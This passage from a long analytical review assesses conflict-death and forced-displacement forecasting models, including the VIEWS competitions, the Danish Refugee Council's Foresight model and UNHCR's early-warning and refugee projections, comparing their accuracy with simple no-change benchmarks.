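Researchers can choose a test that suits their own model, so the VIEWS team has twice invited others to forecast the same thing and be scored in the same way. In the first contest, entrants forecast the change in the number of deaths rather than the number itself. Hegre and colleagues report that most entries scored worse than a forecast of no change on common measures. In PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, the organisers wrote that forecasters had become much better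 at predicting that war or peace would continue, but that sophisticated models still missed changes.

The organisers still judged complex models to be the best individual tools for predicting changes in deaths, and they blamed the models' poor results partly on how forecasts were scored. So they asked for probability distributions in the second contest, the 2023/24 challenge.

Thirteen teams entered 24 models. Each team made test forecasts for every year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before. They also made real forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024, and submitted them before the period began. The organisers published several simple benchmarks to compare the forecasts with.

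The best of these at the country level was Conflictology, the forecast based on the previous 12 months that the last section compared with the zero and no-change forecasts. It treats each of a country's 12 latest monthly death tolls as equally likely for every month of the coming year. If a country had no deaths in ten of those months and 50 in each of the other two, the forecast for each month is a five-in-six chance of no deaths and a one-in-six chance of 50. One version for grid cells also uses the history of the eight surrounding cells, for a total of 108 past values. The organisers added Conflictology after the contest had begun, on the advice of the scoring committee. They credit one of the teams, Drauz and Becker, with using the same idea first.

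In Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, a table of the test results for 2018–2023 lists 16 country-level entries. Six of them beat Conflictology on the CRPS, the contest's main score, where lower is better:

| Country-level forecast | CRPS, 2018–2023 | Compared with Conflictology |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.9 | 9% lower |
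| Observed Markov model | 45.9 | 7% lower |
| ConflictForecast | 47.5 | 4% lower |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 47.9 | 3% lower |
| Muchlinski and Thornhill's two-stage model | 48.3 | 2% lower |
| University of Turin transformer | 48.9 | 1% lower |
| Conflictology | 49.4 | |
| Always zero | 56.8 | 15% higher |
| Brandt's negative binomial model | 132.1 | 168% higher |
| No change | 158.2 | 220% higher |

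The two leading models are fairly simple. ShapeFinder searches for past episodes in which deaths rose and fell in a similar pattern, and uses what happened next as its forecast. Randahl and Vegelius's Markov model puts each country in one of four states: peace, escalation, war or de-escalation. A random forest estimates the chance of moving between states, and a second model estimates how many people die in the violent ones. The Markov model then simulates many possible paths through the states to produce a range of death tolls for each month.

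Mittermaier and colleagues forecast deaths at the grid level in two steps. One model estimates the chance that anyone will die in a cell in a given month, and another estimates how many will die if anyone does. If the chance is 30 per cent, they draw 300 of their 1,000 possible outcomes from the second model and set the other 700 to zero. Their main model beat the best benchmark on the CRPS in all six test years. The margin was 10 per cent in 2018, 4 or 5 per cent in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and less than 0.5 per cent in 2021 and 2022, when far more people died in the area the grid covers.

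The contestants did less well in the real forecasts. In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading at both the country and the grid level. Randahl and Vegelius's model and Brandt's negative binomial model were close behind for countries, though Brandt's had done much worse than always forecasting zero in the earlier tests. ShapeFinder, the best country model in those tests, was not among the leaders that PRIO named. A few months of war in a few countries can evidently change the ranking, so a lead of a few per cent in past tests is weak evidence about which model to use next year.

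Hegre and colleagues planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, after the forecast period ended. Mittermaier and colleagues have since reported that their own models ranked first among all contributions at the grid level in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the real forecasts. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so this ranking does not show whether any entrant overtook it over the full year.

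### Why zeros favour simple forecasts

Hegre and colleagues calculate that 87 per cent of country-months and about 99 per cent of cell-months have no deaths from conflict. If a country has had no deaths in the past year, Conflictology forecasts zero with certainty and gets a perfect score every month that the peace lasts. It also does well when a country is at war, because the past year is usually a decent guide to the next. It fails completely when war breaks out in a peaceful country, but outbreaks are rare and most other models miss them too.

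A model that tries to anticipate outbreaks has to put some probability on violence in many peaceful places, and the CRPS penalises it slightly each time nothing happens. To see how much this matters, suppose that a country has a chance p of suffering v deaths next month, and will otherwise have none. A forecaster puts the chance at q. The CRPS is q²v if the month is peaceful and (1 − q)²v if it isn't, so on average it is

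(1 − p)q²v + p(1 − q)²v = v(q² − 2pq + p)

Someone who always forecasts zero has q = 0 and an average score of pv. A forecaster who puts the risk at q does better only if q² is less than 2pq, so q must be less than twice the true risk, p. If the true risk of 100 deaths is 1 per cent, a forecaster who puts it at 3 per cent averages 1.03, which is worse than the 1.00 for someone who always forecasts zero. Even a forecaster who knows the risk exactly does only slightly better than always forecasting zero, with an average of 0.99.

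So the CRPS gives almost no reward for spotting a small risk. A forecast of twice the true risk scores the same as a forecast of no risk, and anything higher scores worse. But if the base rate for such countries is one in a thousand, an agency could find it very valuable to learn that one of them has a risk somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent.

The CRPS also rises in deadlier years. For Mittermaier and colleagues' main model, the correlation between its yearly CRPS and the yearly number of deaths was above 0.999.

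The organisers knew about some of these problems. Hegre and colleagues chose the CRPS because it accounts for the whole range of forecast outcomes, and because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. They added two other scores. A log score sorts death tolls into 11 groups, such as zero, 1–2, 3–5 and more than 1,000, so that forecasters get credit for probability placed near the actual toll as well as on it. An interval score rewards forecasters for giving a narrow range of likely tolls, but penalises them when the actual toll falls outside it. The organisers also stopped using logarithms of deaths, partly to reward models that forecast more than zero.

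The best model in the country-level tests depended on the score used. ShapeFinder had the best CRPS, the Markov model the best log score and ConflictForecast the best interval score. Only the Markov model and ConflictForecast beat all four country-level benchmarks on all three scores. ShapeFinder did worse than the Conflictology benchmark on the log score.

Mittermaier and colleagues defend their small margins with a simulation. They created artificial data with the same share of zeros as the real data, began with nearly perfect forecasts, and then moved some forecasts of violence to the wrong cells. Each 10 per cent they misplaced raised the CRPS by about 0.018 to 0.027, depending on the year. Their real models had beaten the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, which in the simulation is equivalent to putting another three or four of every 100 violent cell-months in the right place. They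 consider this a real improvement, which seems fair, though it is small.

They also ranked the forecasts country by country. On the CRPS, their model came fifth out of six when they included every country, because it always gives violence a small probability and roughly half of the countries had none. It came first when they kept only the countries and years with deaths. The second ranking helps show where the model is useful, but it shouldn't replace the overall score, because leaving out the peaceful cases after the fact also removes most of the false alarms.

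Schincariol objects to scoring each cell separately. If a forecaster expects 1,000 deaths in one cell and they happen in the next cell, the score counts two errors of 1,000, although the forecast was only about 55 kilometres off and would be excellent for most purposes. He therefore also scores larger conflict zones over six months. For areas without recent violence, where always forecasting zero gives the best error scores, he suggests a separate measure with a high reward for predicting an outbreak. The reward would be hard to set, since a large enough one would favour models that warn of war everywhere. An agency could base the reward on its own costs and losses.

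### Newer models

Several models from 2025 and 2026 have beaten VIEWS, some with much less information. In *The Currents of Conflict*, von der Maase used only past deaths. He fitted smooth curves to the violence in each cell and its surroundings and extended them into the future. On data for Africa from 2015 to 2017, this method did better than a version of VIEWS that used all its groups of predictors. Averaged over 36 months, it did almost as well as the best VIEWS ensemble, and for the first three months it did better.

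In that test, the model ranked violent cells above quiet ones very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. But because violence is rare, its average precision was only 0.27, and an agency working down its list would still have found mostly quiet cells.

In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase replaced the curves with a neural network, HydraNet. It treats monthly maps of violence like frames of a film and predicts the next ones, up to 36 months ahead. He reports better results than the best previous systems, again using only past violence. He suggests that recent deaths are such good predictors because they indicate conditions that nobody measures locally every month, such as a broken ceasefire or a collapse of local authority. If he is right, adding more data on poverty or institutions will not help much in predicting when violence will occur, because these change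 too slowly.

Schincariol adapted ShapeFinder to the grid and compared it with the forecasts that VIEWS had issued for 2022 and 2023. ShapeFinder had the lower error in over 62 per cent of cases, though many of the differences were tiny. Its advantage was clearer in the totals for whole conflict zones. Much of the gain came from places where VIEWS had forecast too many deaths. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, for example, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells and ShapeFinder in each of eight, while seven cells actually had more than seven deaths. The comparison somewhat favours ShapeFinder because Schincariol had tuned it for six-month forecasts, while the VIEWS model was tuned for 36 months.

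*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. Its neural network selects the most useful of more than 100 predictors and estimates the chance of zero deaths separately from the likely number of deaths. In country-level tests covering August 2024 to July 2025, its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 105 deaths one month ahead, compared with 282 for VIEWS. Twelve months ahead, the error was 278 deaths, compared with 505 for VIEWS.

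These margins are impressive, but VIEWS may be too easy to beat. The comparison leaves out a no-change forecast and Conflictology, and VIEWS would not necessarily have beaten either of them over that year. Ukraine alone had 57,166 deaths in the test period, so a forecaster who assumed that the war there would continue at the same rate might also have had a fairly low error.

At the grid level, DynAttn's error one month ahead was about half that of VIEWS, at 5.0 against 10.4. For the sixth and seventh months, January and February 2025, the two models' errors were almost equal, at about 27 and then 50. The likely reason is that M23 took Goma in January. The cell with the most deaths in the test year, 8,814, lies on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, where Goma is.

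It is possible to estimate how badly the models missed. If one cell causes nearly all of the error, the gap between forecast and outcome in that cell is the root mean squared error multiplied by the square root of the number of cells:

27 × √13,110 ≈ 3,100 deaths in January

50 × √13,110 ≈ 5,700 deaths in February

Together these come to about 8,800, almost exactly the number of people who died in the border cell over the whole year. Both models had apparently forecast almost no deaths there, even though eastern Congo had been at war for years. Anyone using either forecast to plan for displacement around Goma would have had no warning of the offensive that emptied its camps.

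### How far conflict can be predicted

Some researchers doubt that better models will solve this. Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argued in *Predicting armed conflict: Time to adjust our expectations?* (2017) that political violence is too complex, and changes too much over time, for anyone to forecast it the way meteorologists forecast the weather. Data on its causes are often poor, and shifts in world politics can make past patterns unreliable. They expected more from short-range forecasts of where violence would occur in an ongoing war than from predictions of new wars.

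*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022), by Samuel Bazzi and co-authors, tested several machine-learning methods for predicting local violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, two countries with unusually good data. The researchers assembled two decades of records on violence, along with hundreds of yearly risk factors. Their models reliably identified places where violence was persistent but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalation. The researchers regarded these countries as a best case and concluded that the results fell short of a workable early-warning system. This is strong evidence because the poor results are hard to blame on bad data.

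One reply is that yearly data were bound to miss the signals that help predict timing. Newspapers change daily, and Mueller and Rauh's results suggest that they contain some warning of violence in countries with a long peace. Mittermaier and colleagues add that violence may look more random than it is because researchers lack information on, for instance, what the leaders of armed groups intend. That may be true, but it helps forecasters little, because commanders usually hide their plans and forecasters can't use data that nobody can collect in time.

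Hegre and colleagues argue instead for forecasts that give probabilities. Before a war, the most likely outcome for the next month is nearly always no deaths, so a forecaster who gives only that outcome will miss almost every outbreak. Probabilities can show that the risk of a very deadly month has risen from one in 1,000 to one in 50. Such a warning is useful even if it doesn't identify the month when war will start, provided that preparing costs little and the probabilities are well calibrated. But such small probabilities are hard to check, and an outbreak after a 2 per cent warning will look like a failed forecast to almost everyone.

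On present evidence, the sceptics are mostly right about timing, but forecasters have shown they can identify dangerous places. How much this helps with displacement depends on the decision. An agency choosing which provinces to stock with tents for the next year can use a conflict forecast, though it should check whether Conflictology would have produced the same list with less work. An agency deciding whether to move staff to a border this month will learn little from a model whose forecasts mostly repeat the recent past.

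## Forecasting national totals one to three years ahead

Forecasters who look a year or more ahead usually predict the total number of displaced people in a country directly, rather than predicting deaths or battles and leaving aid agencies to work out how many people will flee. Agencies use these totals to divide budgets among countries and decide how many staff to hire. The forecasts often come within 10 per cent of the outcome because most of the people in next year's total are already displaced. They are much less reliable at predicting how much the total will change, and a leading forecast for 2025 got the direction wrong.

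### How Foresight works

That forecast came from a model called Foresight. The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation working in about 40 countries, built it with IBM and has used it since 2020. Foresight forecasts how many people from a given country will be living in displacement at the end of a year. The total includes refugees, asylum seekers and internally displaced people, but not those who fled mainly because of a disaster. The model began with Afghanistan and Myanmar. By the time of the council's *Global Displacement Forecast Report 2023* (2023), it covered 26 countries, which accounted for about 92 per cent of the world's displaced people.

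The inputs are 148 indicators from 18 public sources, including the World Bank, ACLED and several UN agencies. They describe a country's economy, security, government, environment and society. Many are published late, and the newest value can be several years old. The modellers fill these gaps by projecting each indicator forward from its past values, so some inputs are themselves forecasts.

Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, describe how the model turns these inputs into a forecast with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups, for example by whether conflict deaths exceeded a certain level, and its prediction for a new case is the average outcome in the matching group. A second tree then predicts the errors of the first, a third predicts the errors that remain, and so on. The forecast is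 the sum of all the trees. Each year ahead has its own set:

ŷ(t + h) = f_h(x(t)), for h = 0, 1, 2 and 3

Here x(t) stands for the country's indicators in year t, and h is the number of years ahead. The modellers use data from 1995 onwards and, as VIEWS does, pair past conditions with later outcomes. The model with h = 0 estimates the current year's total before the official count is published.

This design has predictable weaknesses. Decision trees combine past outcomes, so they rarely forecast numbers much larger than those in the past data. National averages barely change when a war stays in one province. The inputs for each country describe only that country, so the forecast for Ukraine could not account for Russia's preparations to invade.

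Foresight also gives a range around each forecast, but accounts differ on how it is calculated. The council's 2023 report describes a bootstrap, in which the modellers apply the errors of past forecasts to the new one to see how far off it might be. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), a summary prepared for an outside review, calls the result a 95 per cent interval. Nair and colleagues report that they tried the bootstrap, found that errors differed too much from country to country, and instead fitted models for the 25th and 75th percentiles. That range should contain the outcome only half the time, so anyone who mistook it for a 95 per cent interval would prepare for much too narrow a range of outcomes.

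Nair and colleagues also say they had too little data to evaluate the intervals. But by 2023 the council had compared more than 200 forecasts with outcomes, and counting how many outcomes fell inside the intervals would have been a useful start.

Users can also ask what would happen if, say, conflict rose by 5 per cent. Nair and colleagues used simple linear regressions for this, because changing the inputs and rerunning the trees gave unstable results. The regressions estimate elasticities, the percentage change in displacement that goes with a 1 per cent change in an input. If the elasticity for conflict were 0.4, a 5 per cent rise would increase the forecast by 2 per cent, or 60,000 people in a country with 3 million displaced. Some of the elasticities for Afghanistan and Myanmar were not statistically significant, so the modellers substituted an estimate from 25 countries with a history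 of displacement.

The council used these scenarios in 2020 to estimate how many people the effects of Covid-19 might displace in the Sahel. They may be useful in a planning workshop, but an elasticity describes a past correlation, so it doesn't show that cutting conflict by 5 per cent would keep 60,000 people at home.

### The early tests

In their first tests, the developers hid the outcomes for 2010 to 2015, trained the model only on earlier years and compared its forecasts with what had happened. The model card also gives the errors of the no-change forecast, so it is possible to calculate the skill:

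| Country | Years ahead | Foresight's error | No-change error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 1 | 6.9% | 7.0% | 0.01 |
| Afghanistan | 2 | 5.7% | 4.9% | −0.16 |
| Afghanistan | 3 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 0.05 |
| Myanmar | 1 | 8.1% | 15.1% | 0.46 |
| Myanmar | 2 | 15.8% | 19.0% | 0.17 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 20.0% | 22.2% | 0.10 |

In Afghanistan, repeating last year's figure did just as well as the forecast, which had an error of 6.9 per cent. Nair and colleagues call this no-change forecast "very competitive" in long crises like Afghanistan's. Such crises are common. UNHCR calculates that 70 per cent of the refugees and similar groups under its mandate at the end of 2025 were in situations that had lasted five years or more.

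Foresight's errors were larger for Myanmar than for Afghanistan, but Myanmar was where it improved on the no-change forecast. It nearly halved that forecast's error one year ahead, though most of the advantage was gone by the third year.

Foresight did better in a longer test of one-year forecasts, covering 2010 to 2019. Its average error was 8 per cent for Afghanistan and 10 per cent for Myanmar, compared with 11.2 and 15.4 per cent for a forecast of no change. But the test covers only ten outcomes for each country, so a single unusual year can change the average considerably. The developers also chose gradient-boosted trees after trying several methods on years with known outcomes, which tends to make the chosen method look somewhat more accurate than it will be in future years.

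### What an average error of 19 per cent hides

In March 2023 the council reported that 188 forecasts had an average error of 19 per cent. Half were off by less than 10 per cent, and almost two-thirds by less than 15 per cent. About 60 per cent of all its forecasts were too low.

Most of these were tests on past years rather than forecasts anyone used at the time. The evaluation mainly starts in 2015, but Foresight went into service in 2020, with two countries.

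The average error is nearly twice the median because a minority of forecasts were far off. If half the errors were between 0 and 10 per cent, a sixth between 10 and 15 per cent, and a third above that, the worst third must have averaged between 35 and 52 per cent to bring the overall average to 19 per cent. So the typical forecast was fairly close, but about one in three was of little use for planning.

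Even the average error understates the largest misses. Foresight forecast 0.94 million displaced Ukrainians for the end of 2022, and the council estimated the actual number at 13.8 million. The forecast was too low by almost 13 million people, but that counts as an error of only 93 per cent, because a forecast that is too low cannot be off by more than 100 per cent. Including it in the 188 forecasts would raise their average error by just half a percentage point.

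The 188 forecasts probably leave out one year, most likely 2022. Elsewhere in the same report, the council writes that 100 of 214 forecasts were less than 10 per cent off, and the difference of 26 between the two totals equals the number of countries covered. If 2022 is the missing year, about 94 of the 188 earlier forecasts came within 10 per cent, but only about six of the 26 for 2022 did.

Two other misses from 2022 were less serious than they look. In Myanmar, Foresight forecast 2.0 million displaced people and the estimate was 2.8 million. But the number of internally displaced people had risen by more than a million during the year, so a no-change forecast would have missed by more. In Somalia, the forecast was 3.9 million and the estimate was 4.7 million. Foresight excludes displacement caused mainly by climate, and drought displaced more than a million Somalis that year. Some of the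 error probably comes from comparing a forecast of conflict displacement with a count that included drought.

For most decisions the expected change matters more than the total, and an error of 10 per cent in the total can be larger than the change. The council estimated that 6.6 million people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo were displaced at the end of 2022, and Foresight forecast a rise of about 250,000 in 2023, or less than 4 per cent. With an error of 10 per cent, or about 660,000 people, the forecast was compatible with anything from a fall of about 400,000 to a rise of about 900,000. An agency could have relied on it to conclude that millions of Congolese would still be displaced a year later, but it could have reached that conclusion without a model.

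The council has published less about accuracy since then. In 2025 it reported that more than half of its one-year forecasts had been less than 10 per cent off, according to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025). That describes the typical forecast but not the size of the worst errors. The public data page for the Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023), last modified in August 2024, still gave the average error of 19 per cent for 188 forecasts.

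### Four years of published forecasts

Each spring the Danish Refugee Council publishes the combined change in displacement it expects across the countries that Foresight covers. Its *Global Displacement Forecast 2022* predicted a rise of 2.9 million people in 2022, and the 2023 edition predicted a rise of 1.9 million in 2023. CSR.dk's *Displacement is going to increase by more than 6.8 million people* gives the forecast for 2024 as 3.7 million, and a release on DevelopmentAid (2025) gives the forecast for 2025 as 4.2 million.

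These can be set against UNHCR's global totals. UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2022* (2023) gives 108.4 million displaced people at the end of 2022, 19.1 million more than a year earlier. The next year's total was over 117 million, as Arab News' *Global displacement ‘to rise by 6.7m people by end of 2026’* (2025) recalls, and the total for the end of 2024 was 123.2 million. In the table, the error of the forecast is the gap between the change the council expected and the change in the global total, in millions of people:

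| Year | Forecast change | Actual global change | Error of the forecast | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +2.9 | +19.1 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| 2023 | +1.9 | about +9 | about 7 | about 9 |
| 2024 | +3.7 | about +6 | about 2 | about 6 |
| 2025 | +4.2 | −5.4 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

The forecast was more accurate than a no-change assumption in the three years when displacement rose, but much less accurate in the year it fell. Its average error over the four years was about 8.8 million people, compared with 9.9 million for no change. Adding 3 million every year would have given an average error of about 8.4 million. Four years are too few to rank the methods, and the 3 million figure was chosen with hindsight. Still, the forecasts did not show how the years would differ. The smallest forecast rise was for the year war broke out in Sudan, and the largest was for the year the total fell.

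### Why the 2025 forecast was wrong

Adding the council's forecast increase of 4.2 million to the 2024 total gives 127.4 million, which is 8.1 per cent above the actual 117.8 million. The no-change forecast was 4.6 per cent too high, so the council's error was 78 per cent larger (a skill of −0.78).

The comparison is inexact because Foresight covered only 27 countries that year, while the 117.8 million is a worldwide figure. But even allowing for the other countries, the forecast did worse than assuming no change. It would have done better only if displacement in the 27 had risen by more than 2.1 million. Since the world total fell by 5.4 million, displacement elsewhere would then have had to fall by at least 7.5 million. The council estimated that the other countries had only 7 per cent of the world's displaced people, or about 8.6 million, so nearly all of them would have had to go home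 or settle.

The largest errors were in countries that Foresight covers. In its release, the council named seven countries where it expected large increases over two years: Sudan, Myanmar, Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Syria, Yemen and Venezuela. A year later, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027*, the council listed the five countries where displacement had fallen most in 2025. Four of those five were among the seven, and the other was Somalia.

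Syria contributed most to the decline. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and during 2025 about 1.3 million refugees returned to the country and around 2 million internally displaced people to their home areas. Oman Observer's *Fewer forced from homes in 2025, says UNHCR* reports that the number of Syrian refugees fell from 6 million to 4.9 million. Internal displacement fell by 1.4 million, according to IDMC, for a combined decline of about 2.5 million.

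The number of displaced Sudanese fell by roughly 2.1 million, whereas Foresight had forecast a rise of 2.1 million by the end of 2026. The number displaced inside Sudan fell by 2.4 million, while about 300,000 more people fled abroad than came back.

The council published its forecast three months after Assad's fall, when it was widely known that Syrians might return in large numbers. But Foresight's indicators were national figures up to the end of 2024, and Assad was in power for most of that year. The model was also trained on a period when displacement mostly grew. A country analyst could have corrected the Syrian forecast by phoning a border post, which is a good argument for having people adjust the model's output before publication.

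Returns explain only part of the error. They rose by 50 per cent in 2025, or about 4.9 million, to 14.7 million. If returns had stayed at their 2024 level and nothing else had changed, the world total would still have fallen by about half a million instead of rising by 4.2 million as forecast. The rest of the gap must come from fewer people being newly displaced than the model implied, or from changes in the counts, such as the 1.5 million people missing from UNHCR's Congolese figures. The published data do not show how much each contributed.

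The council's publicity made the forecast harder to judge. The release described 6.7 million people being driven from their homes over two years, 4.2 million of them in 2025, but Foresight forecasts the change in the total number of displaced people, after subtracting returns. In 2025, nearly 5.4 million people fled across a border and at least 8.1 million more were newly displaced inside their own countries. A donor who took 4.2 million as the number of people about to flee would have thought the forecast much too low, when it had greatly overestimated the change in the total.

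The 2026 edition forecasts another rise of 4.2 million, this time over the two years to the end of 2027. It uses data up to the end of 2025 and does not include the war that began in the Middle East in February 2026. UNHCR estimated that around 3.2 million people had been temporarily displaced in Iran and about a million in Lebanon. Neither country is among the 26 in the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026), so even perfect forecasts for all 26 would have missed these people. Choosing countries where many people are already displaced makes the forecasts look more accurate and leaves out the places where a new crisis would matter most. UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) gives an unchanged global total for April 2026.

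### The planners' figures

Aid agencies usually take their figures from the Humanitarian Response Plans, in which UN agencies and their partners estimate each year how many people in a country will need help and what that help will cost. Experts on the ground supply the displacement figures. Nair and colleagues compared Foresight's forecasts with the plans for 20 countries. Seven plans had no numerical forecast of displacement, and Foresight was closer to the outcome in 9 of the other 13.

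That is encouraging, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 9 times in 13 about 13 per cent of the time. The result also gives little indication of how far off either forecast was. Nair and colleagues' more important finding may be that agencies don't usually check the planners' figures against what happened, so nobody knows whether the planners are getting better.

The two methods can produce very different forecasts. At the start of 2023, Foresight forecast that the number of people displaced from Myanmar would rise by 350,000 during the year, while the UN expected 1.4 million.

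UNHCR makes its own projections for its budget. Its appeal for the Congolese crisis (UNHCR, 2026) estimated that 8.2 million people were forcibly displaced across the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September 2025 and expected about 9 million by the end of 2026. But at the end of 2025, UNHCR counted 5.7 million internally displaced people. Adding the roughly 490,000 refugees and asylum seekers from other countries who lived there gives about 6.2 million, 2 million fewer than three months earlier. To reach 9 million, displacement would have to rise by 2.8 million in a year, rather than the 0.8 million implied by the appeal.

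It is too early to call this a failed forecast because the end-2026 count is not out. UNHCR's figure was also conditional. According to UNRIC's *DRC*, a UN background page on the country, displacement could reach 9 million if conflict continued at current levels. A planning figure like this serves a different purpose from a forecast. Under the cost-loss rule, a planner may sensibly budget for more people than are likely to come. This becomes a problem when donors read the figure as a prediction, or when the planner never records how likely the bad case was.

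### Projecting refugee numbers for a decade

Demographers need refugee numbers much further ahead, because people who flee or return change the populations of their home and host countries. For its population projections, the UN has assumed that two-thirds of refugees go home within five years. In *Bayesian Projection of Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations*, Susmann and Raftery (2024) tried to replace this rule with a model of how refugee crises usually develop. The model doesn't cover internally displaced people.

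In their model, a crisis grows while war or another cause drives people out, reaches a peak, and then shrinks as people return. Let r be refugees and asylum seekers from a country as a share of everyone from it, at home or abroad, and let λ be the ceiling for that crisis. While r is below the ceiling, the expected yearly change is

ω × r × (1 − r / λ)

The rate ω is positive before the peak and negative after it. If ω is 0.5 and the ceiling is 10 per cent, the share of the population abroad grows by 0.8 percentage points a year when it is at 2 per cent, and by 1.25 points when it is at 5 per cent. At 8 per cent, growth slows to 0.8 points again because most of the people who are going to leave have left.

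The main difficulty is that nobody knows when a crisis will peak. Susmann and Raftery look at how long past crises grew, simulate peaks up to 15 years ahead, and give more weight to those whose timing and size resemble past peaks. Their hierarchical model uses data from other countries to supplement the records of countries with little history. For a country's first crisis, it assumes growth and decline rates close to the average until the crisis's own data support different ones. The model produces thousands of possible paths, which give users both a middle estimate and a range.

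The method was tested by hiding recent years and comparing its middle estimates with the UN rule. One year ahead, its average error was lower than the rule's in all five tests, by 11 to 44 per cent. This advantage did not hold over longer periods. Five years ahead, its error was 8 per cent lower in one of two tests and 5 per cent higher in the other. Ten years ahead, it was 1 per cent lower.

The rule is also easy to beat when refugee numbers are growing, because it always forecasts a decline. In Susmann and Raftery's version, about a third of the refugees in the latest count return home within five years. They did not test the model against a no-change forecast, which would have been harder to beat. They also left out countries where a new crisis began after the hidden period started, so the tests measure how well the model follows a crisis that is already under way. Even for those crises,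 nearly all of its forecasts for 2021, made from data up to 2016, missed in the same direction. They were almost certainly too low, as the rule's were.

The model adds the possibility of returns. With data up to 2021, Susmann and Raftery classed Syria's crisis as still growing, and their method gives some probability to a peak in each of the following years. A demographer could have seen from this that a decline was possible, but would have had no reason to expect one in 2025. Susmann and Raftery warn that the approach may suit emergency planning less well than models that use current information. For population projections, where the exact year matters less, it is a reasonable replacement for a fixed rule.

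### Fifty million environmental refugees

The most notorious long-range forecast of displacement was not based on a model of this sort. In 2005, researchers at the United Nations University warned that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. No such population was evident by then, although nobody could have counted it properly because there was no agreement on who qualified as an environmental refugee. Early projections of this type often took the number of people living in places at risk and assumed that many would have to leave. But people adapt, move a short distance, come back, or are too poor to go anywhere, and those who do leave usually have several reasons. UNHCR (2026), in a technical brief on modelling displacement across Africa, describes the early projections as often catastrophic and not rigorous enough for planning aid. Newer models add climate data to what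 is known about how people already move, but they still lack much of the data on other causes needed to separate a drought's effect from a war's.

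## Forecasting sudden mass flight

A no-change forecast, which repeats the previous year's value, works well for the number of people already displaced but cannot predict a surge. According to workshop slides that UNHCR (2025) published, 439 people fled for every million inhabitants of Rwanda in 1993, and 343,286 in 1994, the year of the genocide. A no-change forecast for 1994 would have been nearly 800 times too low. Syria's figure rose from 559 per million in 2011 to 105,400 in 2012.

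Forecasters can know that violence is coming without knowing how many people will flee. The same escalation can empty one district while most people in another stay home, depending on family ties, money and whether there is anywhere to go. Flight also spreads, and Nair and colleagues mention that displaced people often told interviewers they had left because others were leaving, a motive that no national indicator measures.

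Surges matter more for preparation than slow growth in a long crisis, because aid agencies may have no staff, wells or warehouses where people arrive. UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* (2026) finds that most spikes in refugee flight from a small area last one to three months, so an agency that waits for the official count may start hiring after most people have arrived.

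The lead time determines what an agency can do. With a month's notice it can move shelter materials, medicine and water treatment units closer, according to UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* (2026). With three months it can recruit and train staff and negotiate access with local authorities, and six months may be enough to repair boreholes or support mediation.

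### How UNHCR's model works

For each country, the early-warning model that Henningsen built at UNHCR estimates the risk that many refugees and asylum seekers will leave and the risk that the number leaving will suddenly rise. It estimates each risk one, three and six months ahead. It does not cover people who flee within their own country.

The data run from January 2020 to October 2024 and cover 219 countries. Henningsen counts 46 months, but that period has 58, and UNHCR's 2026 paper on Africa gives 176 countries. It is therefore unclear how much data the model was trained on. The monthly flows are partly estimates, because they come from UNHCR's nowcasts.

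The model uses four thresholds of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 people a year, converted to monthly figures that range from about 167 to about 2,083. UNHCR expects several agencies to respond together at the highest threshold.

Henningsen identifies surges by change-point detection, which divides a country's record into periods within which the average and variability stay similar. If a country has 300 departures a month for two years and then 3,000 a month, the month of the jump is an upward change point. The method needs data from the months after a jump to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, so it can label surges reliably only in hindsight.

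Each month in each country then falls into one of three classes. A surge is an upward change point above the threshold, a steady high flow is any other month above the threshold, and everything else is a low flow. At the lowest threshold, about 3 per cent of cases are surges, 33 per cent are steady high flows and 64 per cent are low flows. A sixfold rise from 20 people a month to 120 counts as a low flow.

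The 95 input variables include food prices, political stability, disasters, news events and records of violence. Henningsen reduces them to five by principal component analysis, which combines variables that tend to rise and fall together into a few weighted sums. For instance, if unstable countries also tend to have low incomes and weak institutions, one sum can represent all three. The five sums preserve about 90 per cent of the variation in the data, and models that used them did better than models that used all 95.

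Much of that variation is probably between countries, since Somalia differs from Sweden in every month of the data. The five sums may therefore describe which countries are fragile better than they describe the small changes that come before mass flight.

The model uses values known at the time of the forecast for most inputs, but for conflict it uses ConflictForecast's prediction for the month being forecast. For example, a forecast made in December 2023 for March 2024 combines December's economic data with the predicted risk of violence in March. Using predicted risk worked better than using older conflict data, but if ConflictForecast misses an outbreak of violence, the displacement model will probably miss the flight that follows.

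The model then compares the classes two at a time, using three sets of gradient-boosted trees, the same method that Foresight uses. It combines their results into a probability for each class.

### What the scores show

At the lowest threshold, the model's log loss was 0.26 one month ahead, 0.28 three months ahead and 0.31 six months ahead, where lower is better. For comparison, a forecaster who always gave the three classes their overall frequencies would have a log loss of

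−(0.03 ln 0.03 + 0.33 ln 0.33 + 0.64 ln 0.64) ≈ 0.76

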